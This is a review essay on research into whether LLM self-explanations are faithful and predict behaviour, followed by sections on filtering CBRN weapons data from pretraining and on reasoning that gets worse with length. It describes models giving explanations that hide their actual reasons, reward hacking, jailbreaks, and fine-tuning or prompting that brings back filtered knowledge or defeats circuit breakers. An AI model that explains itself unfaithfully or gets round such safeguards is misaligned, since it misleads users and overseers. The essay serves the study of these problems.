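An explanation is plausible if it seems correct and coherent to a human reader, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. On a conference poster, Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects a job applicant, a 28-year-old Asian American woman who is a software engineer with limited Python and Java skills. An explanation that cites her programming skills is plausible. But if the model rejected her because she is a woman, that explanation is unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell from its wording.

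Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's answers from its explanations. Unlike faithfulness, it requires that a person be able to use the explanation. For example, a printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to predict the model's answers.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions, or counterfactuals. They call this counterfactual simulatability. For the rejected engineer, a useful related question would be whether the model also rejects a man with the same skills. Earlier studies of written explanations usually had people predict the answer being explained, which the explanation may give away.

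### From eagles to penguins

The paper's opening example is a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions.

GPT-4 did much the same thing when the researchers asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered "no".

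The full test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the explanation and write related questions that it should help a reader to predict.
3. A reader infers the model's answer to each related question from the explanation, or marks the question as unpredictable.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

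The third step caused the most trouble. Suppose a model explains that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Some readers thought they could predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model evidently compares lifespans, but others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't say how long turtles or sharks live.

Chen and colleagues therefore let a reader predict a model's answer to a new question only if that answer follows from (is entailed by) the original question, the model's answer to it, its explanation and common knowledge. If the model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader can predict that it will answer "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", since pigs are omnivores. If it explains only that omnivores can eat meat, the reader can't predict its answer to that question.

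Under this rule, a model that wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores would lose a point for answering "no", even though that answer is consistent with its explanation. The researchers accepted this drawback because they considered it too slow and difficult to check what the model treats as true for every question.

They score each explanation in two ways. Let C\* be the set of related questions x′ that a reader can predict, h(x′) the reader's prediction and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of predictions that match:

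precision = (1 / |C\*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

The term in square brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over C\*. If a reader can predict the model's answers to seven of ten related questions, and five of those predictions are right, precision is 5/7, or about 71%. The other three questions don't affect precision.

An explanation could score 100% by covering only two nearly identical questions. The second measure, simulation generality, is meant to expose this:

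generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C\*

Here α is the similarity of two questions. Seven predictable questions form 21 pairs. One of the three versions of α divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words the two contain between them, leaving out common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3.

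### How precise the explanations were

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two kinds of task. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each item in the Stanford Human Preference dataset has a post and two replies, and the model picks the reply it thinks people preferred. Developers train other models on such judgments, so a bias in the judgments can spread to those models.

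Each model explained itself either before answering (chain of thought) or afterwards (post hoc). The table gives simulation precision in percent.

| | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Human preference | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on the preference data. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chain of thought and post hoc explanation. They had expected chain of thought to do better, because the answer comes after the reasoning and could depend on it.

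The paper's text and table contradict each other on the small difference in precision between the two methods. According to the text, chain of thought is 1.2 points more precise on StrategyQA and 1.3 points less precise on the preference data, but averaging the table's figures gives gaps of the same size in the opposite direction. The mismatch appears in both the 2023 preprint and the published ICML version. It doesn't affect the conclusion that the two methods are about equally precise, but it makes both gaps unreliable as evidence for either method.

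A precision of about 80% overstates how much the explanations help, because a reader can do better than random guessing (50%) without them. The models answered 75.9% of StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader who always predicted the true answer might be right about three times in four, if the related questions are about as hard. The study does not include this comparison.

Chen and colleagues added a comparison with people for the published version. Annotators explained their own answers to StrategyQA questions and then answered related questions. Their explanations reached a precision of 91.5%, against 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. People's explanations therefore also led readers to wrong predictions, but about half as often as GPT-4's.

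To check that the measure can detect bad explanations, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. It makes sense that this is below 50%, since an argument for the wrong answer will mislead readers. The check is easy, though, and doesn't show that the measure can distinguish a good explanation from a slightly better one.

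The preference results need more caution than the StrategyQA results because GPT-4, rather than people, made the predictions. GPT-4 was used because human annotators agreed with each other only weakly on the preference data (0.265 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But GPT-4 was also one of the two models being tested, and it may be unusually good at predicting its own answers.

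### Why human approval may not improve explanations

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and the model learns to produce more of what they rate highly. This would make a model's explanations better at predicting its behaviour only if people preferred the explanations that predict it.

Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and method. The correlation between plausibility and precision was +0.012, or +0.021 when they used ranks. The ratings were noisy, but different raters' scores still correlated at about 0.38.

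Each precision score is based on a few related questions, so it is noisy too. Chen and colleagues argued in the preprint that neither measure's noise could explain the result, but they make this argument only for plausibility in the published version. Noise shrinks correlations, but a strong link is unlikely when the measured correlation is this close to zero.

A rater who reads the Casablanca explanation has good reason to approve of it, because its facts are correct and its logic is sound. The fault appears only when the model answers the pork belly question, which the rater never sees. Rewarding approval could therefore make explanations more persuasive without making them more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The researchers predicted this from a correlation and didn't test it by training a model with human feedback. They suggest rewarding simulatability directly, using a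 language model in place of the human reader.

### Training a model to match its explanations

Chen's next paper on the subject, from the Microsoft internship, tries a simpler kind of training. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, build new training data from questions that already have explanations:

1. GPT-4 reads a question and its explanation and writes follow-up questions that the explanation helps to answer.
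2. Claude 2 answers and explains the follow-up questions, under instructions to stay consistent with the first explanation.
3. The researchers fine-tune a third model, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights, on the result.

Their measure of consistency is the same as simulation precision. On the four datasets used in training, it rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on average, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven datasets not used in training, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.5%. The researchers also tested exact rephrasings of the original questions on these seven datasets and found a similar average gain. They write that every dataset improved on both types of question, but in their table BoolQ fell from 73.9% to 72.3% on rephrasings.

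Average accuracy also rose a little, so the model didn't become more consistent by giving more wrong answers overall. But when the researchers used LLaMA-2 for every step, consistency on StrategyQA rose by 4.4% while accuracy fell by 5.4%.

The method's own illustration shows how a model can become predictable but wrong. If the first explanation is that all birds can fly, the consistent follow-up answer is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". It would be better to change the explanation, and fine-tuning sometimes did that, but in other cases it kept the explanation and changed the answers. For example, when asked whether one Marvel film came out after another, the model gave the two release years both before and after fine-tuning, but its consistency on related questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95.

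Chen and colleagues rightly treat consistency and faithfulness as separate properties, because a model's answers can all fit its explanation even when the explanation leaves out part of what produced them. The hiring model could cite programming skills every time and reject every applicant with weak skills, while also rejecting skilled women in cases that nobody tested. An inconsistent explanation is still a warning sign. If the model's answers break the rule it gave, that rule probably wasn't the whole reason for the first answer, although the model may also have lacked a fact or answered at random.

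So consistency looks more like a requirement for faithfulness than a proof of it. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) trained models to prefer more consistent explanations. Consistency by their own measure improved by 43.1% to 292.3%, but faithfulness improved by 9.7% at most. At Anthropic, Chen returned to faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which is about whether the reasoning that models write out reflects how they reach their answers.

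### Summaries and medical advice

The tests described so far depend on answers with two options. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict something about the content of its next summary, but not the wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small units, such as "key event" or "quotes". A new article counts as predictable if it contains all of the units, and precision is the share of those units that appear in the model's summary of it.

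For medical advice, they checked whether the patient details in the explanation appeared in a new question and whether the model then gave the same suggestions. With human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The same gap appeared in a larger automatic evaluation of three models.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills better than they explain the use of knowledge, but the difference between the summary and medical results could have other causes. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. A new detail can also properly change medical advice. For example, someone with chest pain during exercise should get different advice after mentioning a new high-caffeine supplement.

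The summary scores may also overstate how useful the explanations were. The researchers had told the models to keep these explanations abstract, and almost any competent news summary includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation.

### Predictions with and without an explanation

In January 2026, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They showed 28 volunteers a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

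Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes explanations will keep users from trusting a model too much, although the study is too small to measure a two-point gain in accuracy reliably.

The volunteers scored well below the roughly 80% in Chen's study, probably because they had to guess even when the explanation didn't settle the answer. The change in accuracy also depended on the type of follow-up question. It ranged from −2 to +1 points on questions written by language models, as in Chen's method, and from +2 to +6 points on questions that Hong and Roth made by editing the original in set ways, such as adding a relevant fact.

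Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 points on average for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions the volunteers answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. This is a reason for caution with any study that uses a model in place of a human reader.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report a much larger study of this kind. It covers 18 recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of related cases. The researchers object that questions written by a language model can be unrealistic or test the wrong thing. In an example they take from Chen's paper, a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what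 weight the model would give for a dollar bill. The researchers instead used pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients who differ in one or two details.

Their score is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation removes 0.05 of the 0.20 error, a gain of 25%. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%, or roughly 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

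Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the related case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

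Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The gain was larger with the model's own explanations in every model family, which they take as evidence that models have some access to their own reasoning. But the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the gain therefore came from information that another model could supply by giving a sensible reason for the same answer.

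## Filtering weapons information and testing longer reasoning at Anthropic

Training a model on much of the internet exposes it to some text that could help a person build a weapon. Developers usually deal with this after pretraining by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on users' questions and the model's answers. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and users can still reach it by getting around these safeguards, which is called jailbreaking.

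In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in the first place. They removed information about these weapons from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. Chen is the first of the paper's eleven authors, and Anthropic published it on its Alignment Science blog in August 2025.

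### Why filter before training

The main alternative is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Some methods train the model to assign a lower probability to the unwanted text, and others look for the part of the network that holds the knowledge and alter it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people could still extract the "unlearned" knowledge or the process damaged useful abilities. They also worry about marking harmful documents with special tokens during pretraining so that developers can steer the finished model away from them. The model still learns what the documents contain, and a jailbreak might reveal it.

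Filtering works as follows:

1. A classifier gives every document in the pretraining data a score for harmfulness.
2. The researchers remove all documents that score above a threshold.
3. They pretrain one model from scratch on the remaining documents and another on unfiltered data.
4. They give both models the same tests, some on weapons-related knowledge and some on harmless subjects.

Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which could make a model worse at everything. The researchers drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Training from scratch avoids the main weakness of Chen's earlier data ablation study, in which every model had already learned from clean text.

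The threshold sets the trade-off. A lower one catches more harmful documents, but it also removes more ordinary chemistry and biology.

### A classifier that did better in testing than in use

The candidate classifiers needed very different amounts of compute. The lightest counted matches with a list of terms. The heaviest used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of these gave it a written description of harmful content and asked it to flag documents that fit. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, fell in between.

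The researchers had no documents with known labels to compare them on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines two measures:

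F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model to scan it. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step, but this made the filter worse. Models trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

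Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones for the F1 scores to carry over. The line between harmful and harmless may also be too subtle to describe in a prompt, but a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The test may have favored the prompted classifier because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was classifying text it had written.

Adding the list of terms didn't consistently improve the results either, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the same documents. The researchers chose the small model alone. They read samples of the documents it flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, although this check couldn't measure how many harmful documents the model missed.

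### What the headline figure means

The researchers measured harmful knowledge with WMDP questions, on which random guessing scores 25%. At the threshold they selected, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an error of 0.4 points on each figure. The margin over chance therefore fell from 8.7 points to 5.8:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two thirds of the margin, which is the 33% reduction reported in the post's summary. If the two errors are independent, the reduction could plausibly be from about 28% to 39%. The researchers tried several thresholds and based the headline figure on one of them, which may have slightly exaggerated the reduction.

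The 2.9-point drop is several times larger than the error, so it is good evidence that filtering changed the model's knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge to begin with. If a model picks one of four options at random whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 33.7% means it can answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and 30.8% means about 8%. Neither model would be much help to an attacker, and the experiment can't show how the same filter would affect a model that could answer most of the questions.

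Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model recognizes a fact, while building a weapon is a long project. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Losing a third of the relevant facts might make no difference to them if the missing facts are easy to find elsewhere, or it might stop the project if one is essential.

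The filter did little damage to other abilities. The researchers tested prose, code, mathematics, chemistry and biology, and general knowledge. For prose and code they measured how well the model predicted the text, and for the science and general knowledge questions they counted correct answers. Across the thresholds, filtering didn't seem to hurt performance in four of the five areas. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. At the selected threshold, none of the harmless scores dropped significantly.

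Performance in chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive, as one would expect from subjects so close to the material being filtered. A medium-sized model that knows little advanced chemistry has little of it to lose, so a stronger model could lose more.

### Filtering out ideas about misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering might also make models less likely to misbehave without being told to. Developers could remove research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive people, sabotage work or cheat on its training tasks, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. A model trained without them might be less capable of this behaviour and less prone to it.

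They didn't test this, but there was some reason to think it plausible. In January 2025 Anthropic had published a post whose title states its finding, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A model can probably also learn deception from novels and news reports, which developers are unlikely to remove.

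### Whether the knowledge comes back

The post does not establish how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model on harmful text or by putting information in the prompt. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the same month with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested both methods.

EleutherAI is a nonprofit that publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and fine-tune them. Its researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and a small classifier then reviewed those documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The best versions of the filter brought the models' accuracy on the biology part of WMDP close to chance, with no notable loss of unrelated knowledge.

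That effect is much bigger than the one at Anthropic. A likely reason is that EleutherAI filtered more heavily, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Filtering with the term list alone removed about 10% of the training data, most of it presumably harmless, and general performance barely changed. The researchers took this as a sign that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. Chen and colleagues don't report how much text their filter removed.

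Fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biology papers from the field the test covered brought back some of the knowledge, but they still scored below the unfiltered model. An existing safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to stop producing coherent text when it starts on a dangerous subject, failed after only a little of this training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text weakened the older safeguards, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

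Prompting was far more effective. The researchers wrote questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when given it. Filtering out a subject doesn't remove a model's ability to learn from a prompt, which was the topic of Chen's doctoral research.

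### Finer tools than deleting documents

Deleting a document to remove a harmful passage also removes any useful text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. They mention that GPT-2 learned some French from scraps of it in English web pages, which suggests that a model can learn from fragments a document filter would miss.

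They tried two versions. In one, the model reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, the tokens are also hidden from the model behind a placeholder. Because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

Filtering by token removed as much medical knowledge as filtering by document, but less knowledge of biology. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with size. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. There had been concern that they couldn't,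 because a model might need to know a subject to recognize it.

Anthropic has also worked on a method, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), that reserves some of a model's weights for the unwanted subject so that developers can erase them after training. In a test on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed less other knowledge than filtering did and worked better when text was wrongly labelled.

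Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project at AE Studio with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it updates the virology neurons and leaves the general weights partly or wholly frozen. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards removes most of what the model learned about the subject. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 combinations of kept and deleted subjects, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each combination. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* discusses Chen's experiment and calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

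GRAM matched filtering at every model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well. When half the data was unlabeled, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did. This matters because no classifier will find every harmful document in trillions of tokens.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) presents the newest method, which alternates normal training on filtered data with steps that push the model away from medical knowledge. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone.

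### Looking it up or working it out

All these methods control what a model has learned, but a capable model has other ways to get information. It can search the web, and EleutherAI's test with abstracts suggests that a filtered model would then do nearly as well as an unfiltered one. It might also work out missing facts from general science, as people originally did. A developer could filter out more biology and chemistry, but the model would then be less useful to scientists and doctors. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from general knowledge.

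A company can control what its model looks up, at least when users reach the model through the company's own service. EleutherAI proposes giving trusted users' models access to a database of sensitive material and blocking it for everyone else. A company can't enforce this on a model that people run on their own computers. Such a model has no outside classifiers either, so filtering is one of the few safeguards left, and it still hinders people who don't have the right documents. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to stop an attacker with plenty of good data.

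Filtering still helps when monitoring is off, because a model can't reveal from memory what it never learned. A company that can catch its model using weapons information from the web might also catch it using the same information from memory, which would make filtering unnecessary if the monitoring were always on. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

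The evidence on whether models can work out the filtered information for themselves is harder to interpret. Filtering set larger models back further relative to unfiltered models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger filtered models were still better at the filtered subjects than the smaller ones. An attacker cares about this absolute ability rather than the gap from an unfiltered model. In the studies that compared model sizes, the largest model had 5 billion weights, and the researchers mostly measured how well the models predicted text, so how much a frontier model could reconstruct is still an open question.

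*Position* (2026) objects that improvements in filtering will also help censors, because a classifier that finds weapons information can also find historical events or opinions that a government dislikes. This is a fair concern, although it applies to almost any method for controlling what a model says.

### Filtering in Anthropic's released models

Anthropic's public documents don't establish whether it filters weapons information out of the training data for the Claude models people use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification." Anthropic's online model reports (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use nearly the same words. "Classification" could mean a filter like Chen's or just sorting text by quality.

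Other documents are no more specific. The February Risk Report lists Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, access controls and payments to people who find jailbreaks. Pretraining filtering isn't on the list, but Anthropic redacted one of the items. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an EU disclosure, describes no content removal other than that of illegal material.

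OpenAI has disclosed more on this point. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model, reusing CBRN filters from GPT-4o.

Any such filtering at Anthropic hasn't been enough by itself. In the September system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has the same weights, and Anthropic relies on safeguards around the model to block such help.

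### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A month before the filtering post, Chen was one of 14 authors on *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. More reasoning usually helps, but the researchers built tasks on which it makes the answers worse. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and is asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. The researchers asked 2,500 of these questions and varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They gave the model a larger or smaller reasoning budget, and they also let it decide how long to reason and then ranked its answers by length.

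With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time, but as its reasoning grew longer, accuracy fell to about 85 to 90%. It often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. The drop with larger reasoning budgets is the better evidence that length itself did harm, because a model that chooses its own length may write more when it is already confused. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose its own length. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. Gema and colleagues designed the questions to mislead, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The results are a reason for caution about cluttered prompts, such as those that include loosely related search results, though developers have since replaced the tested models several times.
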